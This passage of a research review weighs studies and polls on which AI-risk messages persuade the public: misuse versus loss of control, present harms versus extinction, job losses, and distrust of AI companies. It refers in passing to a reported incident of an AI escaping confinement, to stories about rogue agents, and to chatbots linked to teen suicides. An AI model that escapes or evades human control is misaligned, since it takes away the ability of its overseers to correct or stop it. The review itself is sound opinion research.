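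The firm had expected to need present harms first, but had not expected to need a real incident. Both scripts followed the order it expected to work, and it doesn't report testing any other. Someone who opened with Hugging Face and skipped the data centres might do just as well.

In the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" as a general idea. A campaign that only needs people to approve of specific rules may not have to persuade them that AI could go rogue.

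### Experiments that come close

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned people to a misuse argument, a loss-of-control argument or neither. The closest experiments either combine the two arguments or leave one out.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) combined the two kinds of argument. They surveyed 815 Americans before and after reading several pages about AI, and randomly assigned 97 of them to articles about catastrophic risks and major societal harms. Those readers' views of AI shifted substantially. One set of questions was about loss of control, including whether people may become unable to turn off advanced AI. But the articles covered a mixture of dangers, so we can't tell which ones changed readers' views.

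Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, compared warnings about existential risk with warnings about present harms, which is a separate question from whether the danger comes from misuse or loss of control.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, that included no story about AI escaping human control. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one short story about a harm such as a deepfake, a biased facial recognition system or a chemical weapon. Every story raised concern. The most compelling was about a single victim of a nerve agent that someone had designed with AI, a clear case of misuse. Most of the other stories described much smaller harms, so this result is not very surprising.

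Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, did the reverse and left out misuse. Wilson randomly gave 100 people, 20 of them friends and relatives, one of four texts about catastrophic risk and asked how it had affected their concern. Answers counted from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned":

| Text | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| A story in which people gradually lose control of AI | 1.88 | 2.04 |
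| Experts are worried | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| An analogy with an eight-year-old, to explain superintelligence | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| AI takes its goals literally and seeks power to achieve them | 1.24 | 1.60 |

With 25 people per text, the differences in concern were well within the range of chance (p = 0.179). People were also reporting their own change of mind, which they do badly, on a scale with three options for more concern and one for less. The pilot therefore can't support Wilson's conclusion that concern is easy to raise. It does give a reason to doubt that loss-of-control arguments can be tested as a single category. The story and the text on literal goals are both loss-of-control arguments, and the gap between them (0.64 points) was the largest in the study. If that gap is real, an experiment that compared one loss-of-control text with one misuse text could favor either kind of argument,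 depending on how good an example of each it used.

### Why misuse might be easier to believe

If misuse arguments are more persuasive, as the AI Impacts ranking hints and the Quinnipiac poll suggests, one explanation is that misuse has a human culprit. Everybody knows that some people want to kill, steal or rule, so someone warning about misuse only has to show that AI would make those people more dangerous, while someone warning about loss of control has to explain why a machine would want anything. Wilson reports that sceptical friends often raised this objection, saying that AI is just a machine without desires and asking why it would ever turn malicious.

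If the lack of a culprit were the main obstacle, describing AI as more like a person might help. Hou and colleagues tested roughly this with the other 718 participants. Some read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read the same article without the human-like language, where the phrase became "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on any of the views they measured, including fear of losing control. But these were neutral explainers, and human-like language might matter more in an article meant to frighten people. The AI Impacts ranking also counts slightly against the missing-culprit explanation, because "speed" has no culprit and still finished in the top three.

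Another possible explanation is that people judge how likely something is by whether they can recall anything like it. They have heard of nerve gas attacks and ransomware, but until recently they had never heard of an AI escaping confinement. In the Engagious groups, participants dismissed loss of control in one round but took it seriously in the next, once the script contained an example. This fits the explanation well, although the two rounds presumably involved different people, which is another reason for caution. The nerve-agent story in Ward's experiment fits less well because it was hypothetical, while the other stories came from news reports, but the weapon itself was familiar.

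If misuse arguments have an advantage because misuse is more familiar, that advantage should shrink as loss-of-control incidents accumulate, and results from 2024 may already be out of date. The Quinnipiac poll is weak evidence against this, since misuse still led comfortably after weeks of stories about rogue agents. But most Engagious participants had missed the Hugging Face story when it broke, so many Quinnipiac respondents may have missed it too.

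There is only poor evidence for the common claim among campaigners that people dismiss loss-of-control arguments because "AI takes over" reminds them of films like *Terminator*. In the second Engagious round, which was the one where the argument worked, participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several *Star Trek* episodes. Films may make loss of control seem silly when there is no real case to point to, and easier to picture when there is one. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that competing priorities, rather than science fiction, were the leading objection among the 26% who rejected the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction in 2023. Of this group, 36% said other priorities mattered more, and climate change was a frequent example.

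The difference might also come from how the arguments are presented rather than from who causes the harm. Misuse arguments tend to describe a scene and a victim, while loss-of-control arguments tend to present a chain of reasoning about goals. In Ward's experiment, stories about one identifiable person raised concern more than statistical versions of the same harm, and readers' ratings of vividness accounted for the difference. The effect was small, at 0.06 on the study's scale of concern, but it is consistent with Wilson's pilot, where the loss-of-control text that told a story scored higher than the three explanatory ones.

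Familiar precedents look like the best explanation for now, mainly because the Engagious result is hard to explain otherwise, but that result comes from a few focus groups with no control. A controlled experiment could have all participants read about the same engineered virus killing the same number of people. It would randomize whether a terrorist makes the virus with AI's help or an AI makes it on its own initiative, and whether the text opens with a real incident of AI escaping control. If the culprit is what matters, the terrorist version should persuade more people with or without the incident. If precedent matters more, adding the incident should greatly reduce the difference between the two versions.

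Such an experiment would need around 12,500 people to show that the incident narrows the gap between the two culprits by 0.1 standard deviations. That is four times as many as it would take to detect a gap of that size, because the researchers would be comparing two differences, each with its own noise. Asking everyone about their concern before the experiment as well as after could cut the number to about 4,500.

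## Present harms compared with catastrophic risk

Campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe often talk to the public about present harms instead, such as lost jobs or chatbots that harm children. They expect these subjects to win more support, and they hope people will then also back rules against catastrophic risk. Researchers have compared the two kinds of message in several ways, with results that look contradictory at first. They have hardly tested whether support for one kind of rule leads to support for the other.

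### Which message would make people act

The main evidence for leading with present harms is a MaxDiff test in which American respondents picked the messages most likely to make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues ran it on October 20 and 21, 2025. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to engage the public on AI risk.

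Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third, with modest scores. People picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst on the screen more often than as the best, and existential risk came last.

The ranking only partly favors present harms over catastrophe. Messages about an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, which would be a catastrophe, ranked above messages about inequality or mental health, two problems people can already see around them. The ranking is better evidence against talking about extinction than against talking about catastrophe in general.

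Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could greatly lower a theme's average score. Without the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," the mental health theme would have averaged zero, meaning that people picked its other two messages as best about as often as worst. The extinction theme could have had a similar problem, but jobs and children came out ahead however the researchers phrased the messages, so better writing probably wouldn't have moved extinction to the top.

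Which subject ranks first also depends on what else is on the list. This list left out misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, which ranked highest in Clearer Thinking's ratings.

People also may not know what would make them act. Jobs won a contest on that question, but in focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, even though they cared deeply about jobs. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

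The paper's abstract puts extinction last "across all demographics", which overstates the result. Extinction ranked second to last in some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but they think most people react differently, for three reasons. People avoid thinking about their own death and become defensive when reminded of it, which psychologists call terror management theory. People underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly becomes far more powerful feels unrealistic. And people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, which is hard when the event has never happened to anyone.

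The researchers call their use of these theories "inferential" and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for it. The MaxDiff test couldn't provide any because it records which messages people chose, not why.

Some of the results don't fit well with the explanation that people were mainly avoiding the subject of death. Weapons of mass destruction are also a reminder of death, yet they came third. Children came second, even though focus groups discussing children kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides news reports had linked to chatbots. Personal relevance explains why jobs and children did well, but mental health is personal too, and it did poorly. A simpler possibility is that respondents picked whatever they already worried about, which would put extinction near the bottom even if nobody felt any special resistance to it.

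If extinction does lack personal relevance, campaigns could try to make it feel more personal. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about how a future event would affect their own lives. They tested it in two experiments, one on cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and one on a cyberattack on satellites (894 people), but did not test it on AI risks.

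In both experiments, people who wrote a story with the system felt closer to the issue than people who read an expert's story about it, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The effect on policy support varied more between the experiments. Support rose by 0.54 standard deviations for protecting satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. The science funding effect was 0.10 when the comparison was with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, which could be due to chance.

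Making a risk feel personal doesn't reliably change what people want done about it. Part of the gap may exist because the researchers asked different policy questions in the two experiments. Effects also tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject, which is mildly encouraging for efforts to make extinction risk feel personal.

### What extinction headlines do to other worries

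Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three randomised experiments in 2024, using the online panel Prolific. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every experiment included every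 question.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
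| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
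| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance.

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or about 6% of its range. On the ten-point scale, the effect was about 3% of the range and was not statistically significant after the adjustment.

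Only one result suggests that reading about existential risks distracts people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed significance. The larger June experiment found a slight rise. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely.

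If anything, reading headlines about existential risk seems to make people more worried about immediate harms too. In all three comparisons of capability, these headlines raised ratings for immediate harms by about half to two-thirds as much as they raised ratings for existential harm. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the result when it concludes that the headlines clearly increased concern about immediate risks, because only the February result survived the adjustment.

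The post makes a better point about the ranking of the two risks. Hoes and Gilardi write that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks, but they base this on ratings of likelihood, capability and impact. Participants in the June experiment rated immediate harms as more likely and AI as more capable of causing them, but rated the impact of the two risks about equally. Someone can think extinction is less likely than biased hiring software and still worry more about extinction. Similarly, the finding that the headlines raised concern about catastrophe is based on the capability question, and a reader who decides that AI could cause extinction may not think it will.

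Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, responded to the paper by admitting in a public post that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. In the post, he distinguishes the effect on individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for policy. An experiment with headlines can't show whether one cause takes money or legislators' time from another. Hoes was also fairly careful in the University of Zurich press release, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

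### Losing a contest and still changing minds

Extinction could come last in the MaxDiff test even though extinction headlines changed people's views, because the two studies made different comparisons. MaxDiff compares an extinction message with messages about other subjects, while Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction headlines with no headlines. Someone who fears being laid off may choose the jobs message on every screen and still come away from five extinction headlines thinking that AI is more dangerous than they had realised. Respondents were also asked different questions, about what would make people act in the MaxDiff test and about what AI could do in Hoes and Gilardi's study.

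Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought AI was less likely to cause existential harm than immediate harm. Headlines about existential risk still made them see AI as more capable of causing existential harm.

An experiment from May 2024, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, gives some idea of how much a message about present harms changes policy views when people read it alone. A control group of 1,330 Americans read only a definition of AI. Another 829 also read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education, and 877 read an equally long article on how it would make them worse. The negative article warned, for example, that students might stop learning to write and spend more time with devices than with teachers.

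These were the effects on seven-point scales, compared with the control group:

| What people were asked about | Positive article | Negative article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +0.21 |

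The journal article gives identical figures in the second and third rows, so one pair may be a copying error. The negative article also made people 0.22 points less confident that science solves problems, which a campaign for better science-based rules might not want.

The comparison is flawed because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. Some impatient respondents therefore stayed in the control group while similar people were removed from the other two. The unequal group sizes suggest that many people may have been removed this way, unless the researchers planned a larger control group. This problem is unlikely to explain an effect of 0.80, but the effect of 0.21 for regulation is less certain.

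Even if the results are taken at face value, the negative article changed support for regulation only about a quarter as much as it changed beliefs about AI's impact. Many people probably already thought regulation was important, so support had less room to increase.

Comparing the 0.80 with Hoes and Gilardi's quarter of a point also doesn't show that present harms persuade better, because the experiments used different scales, questions and amounts of text. An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used single sentences. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read that it brings many dangers and could end humanity, and 58% among those who read no such sentence. Text length could explain most of the difference in results between these experiments.

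### Does support carry over to rules on catastrophe?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to start with present harms to win protection from catastrophic ones. They suggest that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead politicians to require safety tests before release and independent audits, impose legal liability, and protect whistleblowers. The same rules would help against catastrophic risks. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into one cause. They call this analogy a heuristic rather than a prediction, and they accept that a campaign could stall at something like age limits for chatbots.

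The argument claims that people who hear about present harms become more willing to support rules against catastrophe, and that a rule written for a present harm will also cover catastrophic ones, whatever the public thinks about them. Survey experiments can test only the first claim, because the second is about law rather than opinion.

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether reading about present harms changes people's support for rules against catastrophic risk. Researchers would have to ask about a rule that makes sense mainly as protection against catastrophe, such as a limit on how powerful AI systems may become. Asking about safety tests wouldn't be enough, because someone could want those purely to protect children from present harms.

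In the *Science Communication* experiment, people who read about everyday harms agreed more strongly (by 0.31 points) that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. This general preference for caution could extend to catastrophic risks, but the experiment included no questions about catastrophe, and participants may have been thinking of misdiagnoses and bad schools.

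Search data hint, more weakly, that attention to a present harm may carry over to extinction risk. When news of Adam Raine's suicide broke in August 2025, searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" and "AI extinction" also rose. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the rise in extinction searches as incidental, but it is also consistent with carryover. However, searching for a topic doesn't show support for a policy, and something else in the news could have prompted the searches.

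Other evidence suggests that people keep extinction separate from their other worries about AI. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American survey, concerns about eight specific uses of AI, including threats to people's jobs, scam phone calls and a robot recommending cancer treatment, were correlated strongly enough to form a single scale, with a reliability of 0.87 out of 1. But when Hoes and Gilardi ran a factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, existential and immediate risks fell into different groups. A campaign about jobs might therefore raise worry about scams without raising worry about extinction much. Neither result settles whether it would, because two opinions can be correlated without a change in one causing a change in the other.

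The Engagious dial tests are also slight evidence against carry-over. The first script opened with present harms, which may have helped participants keep listening, but they took catastrophic risk seriously only in the second round, once the script included the Hugging Face story.

Polls can't show whether arguments about present harms, such as job losses, increase support for AI safety rules, because support for some of these rules is already very high. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, so a campaign about jobs could raise support by at most 14 percentage points.

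Advocates sometimes cite Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction warnings don't reduce concern about immediate harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post that argues for opening with harms people already recognise, calls this good news. The finding is reassuring for campaigners who lead with extinction, but it doesn't show that leading with present harms increases concern about catastrophe, as a commenter under *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* pointed out.

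However, Hoes and Gilardi's publicly available data could help answer that question. One of their groups read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. Comparing that group with the control group would show whether headlines about present harms make catastrophe seem more likely, but not whether they change which rules people want.

Whether a law prompted by present harms also reduces catastrophic risk depends on which rule people ask for. The same commenter argued that halting AI development would address both, but that people who see a present harm as the real problem will look for a narrower fix. If they want chatbots to be safe for teenagers, a company can meet that demand and go on building more powerful models.

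## Job-loss arguments

Jobs ranked first in the MaxDiff test by Trippenbach and colleagues, but that ranking can't show whether hearing about job losses changes what people want from government. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), using a sample of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

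Many people expect AI to destroy jobs, and earlier economic shocks set off bitter political fights, yet party leaders in all three countries hardly mentioned AI in their Facebook posts or election programmes. The researchers asked whether politicians were overlooking an issue that could win them support.

### What people believed beforehand

Most respondents knew little about the technology. Only about 12% could say, to within five, how many industrial robots their country had per 1,000 workers, and most guessed too high. Just 24% knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by predicting patterns. The others thought that chatbots follow fixed rules or copy the human brain.

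Even so, two-thirds of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 24% expected it to create more. In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI.

### Three speeches by an imaginary politician

Everyone outside the control group read one of three short speeches. In the pessimistic one, a politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and rising profits for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician predicted new and better jobs and promised to promote AI. The balanced speech combined the two. Because the pessimistic speech also included some of the argument about company power, its effects can't be attributed to job loss alone.

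These were the effects in percentage points, compared with the control group. Figures in parentheses were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Pessimistic speech | Balanced speech | Optimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | +6.7 | +4.0 | −2.6 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | +12.1 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
| Willing to sign any petition | (+0.8) | −3.5 | −3.0 |
| Willing to sign the petition to protect workers | (+0.9) | (−1.4) | −2.3 |
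| Willing to sign the petition to promote AI | (−0.9) | −3.4 | (−1.3) |

The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention from 64% to about 71%, a respectable effect for a speech of three short paragraphs. The 12-point rise in mentions of job losses is less impressive because respondents had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue, and some may have repeated what they had just learned.

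No speech clearly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. Battiston and colleagues asked what people expected to happen to jobs in general, but only before the speeches, so they couldn't measure whether the speeches changed those expectations.

The quiz also caused some people to quit. The registered plan, *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (2024), called for 2,900 people per group, but the control group, which had no quiz, ended up with 3,304 and the pessimistic group with 2,650. Younger, poorer and less educated people were more likely to quit at the quiz. When the researchers reweighted the groups to match, the effects became slightly stronger, so dropout probably didn't cause them.

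The effects didn't last. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention. A follow-up of that size could easily have missed an effect half as large as the original.

### Italy, Germany and the United States

Battiston and colleagues describe the results as similar in all three countries. For demand for intervention, that is doubtful:

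| Speech and outcome | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic: politicians should intervene | +6.3 | (+2.7) | +10.8 |
| Pessimistic: mentions job losses | +11.5 | +7.0 | +17.3 |
| Pessimistic: willing to sign any petition | (+2.4) | (+1.2) | (−0.7) |
| Balanced: willing to sign any petition | −5.1 | (−2.2) | (−3.0) |
| Optimistic: politicians should intervene | −5.7 | (−2.4) | (+0.4) |
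| Optimistic: willing to sign any petition | −5.1 | (−1.4) | (−1.9) |

The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 8.1 points more in Italy than in Germany. The standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so chance alone would rarely produce it in a single comparison. But with so many possible comparisons, one or two are bound to show large differences by chance.

Only Americans became significantly less willing to sign the petition after the balanced and optimistic speeches, but their results differ from the German and Italian ones by no more than chance could explain. The pessimistic speech had no clear effect on signing in any country.

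### Which policies gain support

Wanting politicians to "intervene" leaves open what they should do. Respondents could tick as many as they liked of nine policies, which the researchers sorted into five groups. These are the effects among the 95% who said they had paid attention:

| Policy | Pessimistic speech | Balanced speech | Optimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxing firms that use robots | +2.4 | (+0.5) | (−1.6) |
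| Regulating AI and social media, or breaking up big tech | +2.5 | +4.8 | +2.4 |
| Redistribution, including minimum wages and a universal income | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| Education and training | +3.3 | +5.1 | +5.7 |
| Tax credits for innovation | (+0.4) | +3.9 | +3.8 |

The pessimistic speech, about vanishing jobs, and the optimistic speech, about new ones, raised support for redistribution by exactly the same amount. Reading any speech about AI may have led people to select more policies, and comparing the two speeches removes that general effect. Only the robot tax had more support after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one, by 4 points. Support for training was slightly lower after the pessimistic speech.

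Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that AI could replace workers in a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), the forecasts, taken together, raised concern about technological unemployment but didn't change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

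UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. The 2026 and 2030 forecasts may have narrowly missed significance, so this result doesn't establish that distant forecasts raise more worry.

The lack of policy effects also doesn't contradict the European and American results above. If Menon and Zhang's four groups were about equal in size, their pooled comparison could reliably detect only effects of 6 or 7 points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, and would usually have missed shifts of 2 or 3 points. Zhang had found much the same before chatbots became popular. In three experiments described in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), making people more aware of automation didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers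 for it.

A more personal message may have a larger effect. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli, Colantone and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of AI performing a core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. This finding and the robot-tax result suggest that job-loss messages build more support for policies that restrain the technology than for policies that compensate the people it harms. Menon and Zhang's result for limits on automation is a reason to be cautious about this conclusion.

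Polls also find that people prefer jobs to cash payments. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), 54% of respondents said government should prioritise creating good jobs for people who lose work to AI, while 17% chose direct income support. TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026) reports a similar preference in a global survey. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers* (2026), a language model helped sort 4,402 written answers about government's role in economic change from AI. Of these, 36% called for regulation to limit job losses, 15% for education and training, and 12% for help with changing jobs.

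### Do people treat job risk as their own problem?

Nearly two-thirds of the control group asked politicians to intervene, which suggests that most people don't see job risk as a private matter. In contrast, the focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that people see it as a reason to retrain rather than to act politically.

The petitions are a better test because they required people to do something. In the control group, 45% said they would sign one, with 17% choosing the petition to protect workers, 16% a balanced one and 12% the one to promote AI. At the end of the survey, respondents got a link to their chosen petition on Change.org. About 4,900 people across all groups had said they would sign, but only 320 did. Of those who signed, 52% signed the balanced petition, 36% the one to protect workers and 12% the one to promote AI.

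Battiston and colleagues had hoped to match signatures to questionnaires by their timing, but they couldn't trace the signatures to the speeches, so the measured effects are on willingness to sign. We don't know whether the pessimistic speech produced any extra signatures. Its effect on willingness was probably between −1.7 and +3.3 points, so a large increase is unlikely. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, describes the effects of the other two speeches but not this one.

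So the focus groups may have been right that people don't act but wrong about why. A low signing rate is weak evidence that people feel personally responsible, because many people ignore any link at the end of a survey, and the survey included no petition on another subject for comparison.

Another explanation is that people see job loss as a serious problem for other people. In the Blue Rose Research poll, 79% worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, but 56% worried that they or a relative would lose a job to it within a year. Clearer Thinking found that 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. In Britain, 55% of workers were not worried about AI replacing their own job, according to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest,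 study finds*.

Some workers do fear losing their own jobs to AI. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) report in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that American workers see, on average, a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. But that average could come from a frightened minority and a majority who feel safe.

The pessimistic speech seemed to mobilise only the groups least likely to have jobs to lose. Willingness to sign rose by 6.7 points among over-65s, which implies that it fell slightly among younger people as a whole. It also rose by 5.1 points among people not in work, education or training, many of whom were probably the same retirees. The researchers checked more than a dozen groups, so these results could be due to chance. If the effects are real, they fit the idea that people with jobs think first about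 how to keep them.

Talking about job losses might discourage people from taking part in politics. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) draws on experiments and survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), Granulo suggests telling people that democratic choices can still shape AI's future. The pessimistic politician did roughly that by promising to protect workers, which may be why the speech didn't make people less willing to sign.

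### Why worry about jobs had not divided the parties

Battiston and colleagues think politicians had good reason to stay quiet. Parties usually want issues that set their voters against the other side's, but the speeches tended to move people towards the middle. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention mainly among people who had started out pessimistic, while the pessimistic speech raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. Parties also can't be sure which voters to appeal to, because nobody knows who AI will harm most.

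To measure division, the researchers used a simple index:

polarisation = 4 × share choosing the optimistic side × share choosing the pessimistic side

The index equals 1 when people split evenly between the two extremes, and 0 when one extreme has no supporters. Measured by the petitions people were willing to sign, the balanced speech lowered the index by 0.095 and the optimistic speech lowered it by 0.037, while the pessimistic speech raised it by 0.013. The claim that political messages about AI bring people together therefore rests on the balanced and optimistic speeches, which a campaign about job losses would not use.

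A bigger limitation is that the politician had no name or party. Issues often become divisive when a party's leader takes a side and supporters follow, which this experiment couldn't test. Liberals and conservatives have diverged over the risk of extinction from AI, so voters can split over AI even if these speeches didn't cause it.

Low salience may explain more of the silence. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research's polling ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue in a year. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, argues that Americans were not close to a real backlash, which would involve demands for specific, punitive policies. The campaign group Working Families Power found 70–80% agreement that government should act on AI job losses, and its representative told The New Republic in June 2026 that both parties were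 missing a "political layup". These views are compatible, because a party gains little from a popular position if few people vote on it but might gain a lot by being first to make voters care about the issue.

### Safety rules or only labour policy?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether messages about job loss, or about present harms in general, raise support for safety rules on advanced AI. The closest option in the speech experiment was stronger regulation of "AI and social media", which the survey defined as protecting privacy, limiting facial recognition and giving people control of their data. Combined support for this option and for breaking up big tech rose just as much after the optimistic speech as after the pessimistic one.

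Blue Rose Research tested how an advertisement about lost jobs affected support for Democrats. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a British trial of 3,467 adults that measured willingness to act on different AI harms. Everyone in the Engagious focus groups heard about jobs before the safety rules, so their support for the rules can't be attributed to the jobs message.

The best available clue to whether worry about jobs spread to worry about AI in general is the reasons people wrote down after the speeches. Besides job losses, the researchers counted other objections to AI, a category that seems to have included security risks, harm to humanity and distrust of AI companies. One example under security was that AI could destroy human civilisation. If the worry had spread, these other objections should have become more common after the pessimistic speech, but overall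 they didn't. In Italy, where the speech raised concern about jobs the most, they became about 5 points less common, perhaps because each person could give only two reasons and job losses took up one of them.

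## Arguments about the power of AI companies

The politician in the job-loss experiment blamed "tech tycoons", and many campaign messages are mainly about AI companies. Someone can agree that these companies have too much power, and that only binding rules will make them accountable to the public, without believing that AI might ever escape human control.

### Three versions of the argument

One argument is that companies will put profit ahead of safety, so their promises deserve little trust. Diffusion's *California AI Compass* reports that Californians reject industry self-policing for this reason. Another is that AI will increase inequality, because its owners will get richer while everyone else earns lower wages or pays higher electricity bills. A third is that AI companies should be legally accountable for harm they cause and face inspections, fines or lawsuits, as a carmaker would.

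Many messages mix arguments about inequality, untrustworthy companies and weak incentives to be careful, but these support different policies. Higher taxes would reduce inequality, but a heavily taxed company could still release a dangerous model. Outside inspections make sense if companies can't be trusted. Liability gives even an honest company a reason to be careful, though it works less well for catastrophes too large for the company to pay for.

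Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for Democrats and their allies, has asked Americans about something close to each version. The table compares people who voted for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in 2024:

| Version | Statement | All | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Decisions about AI should not be left to a small group of private tech companies | 69% | 72% | 68% |
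| Inequality | America is rigged for the elite | 64% | 88% | 41% |
| Accountability | Tech companies should pay for the American jobs AI eliminates, and should not make unlimited profits | 55% | 64% | 46% |

The parties differed by 47 points on the inequality statement but barely at all on the distrust statement. Part of this contrast may come from how the questions were written. The inequality question did not mention AI, and respondents could choose an opposing statement instead. On the distrust question, they could only say whether they agreed, a format that tends to produce agreement. Even so, a campaign that needs Republicans would probably do better to talk about who makes the decisions than about who gets rich.

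Distrust also depends on which companies people have in mind. In Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), 27% of respondents trusted tech companies to do the right thing in developing AI, yet 78% had a favourable opinion of Google, a leading AI developer. Only 29% had a favourable opinion of OpenAI, and 79% hadn't heard enough about Anthropic to say.

It isn't clear that distrust of technology firms makes people want AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive. But the analysis held perceived risk constant, so it would have missed any increase in support that came from distrust making AI seem riskier.

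The inequality version has the opposite problem. People believe it, but it may not move them to act. Diffusion's *UK Compass* found that 68% of people in Britain expect AI to benefit mainly the wealthiest households and corporations, but inequality messages did poorly in Trippenbach and colleagues' MaxDiff test.

### From opinions about AI to votes for Democrats

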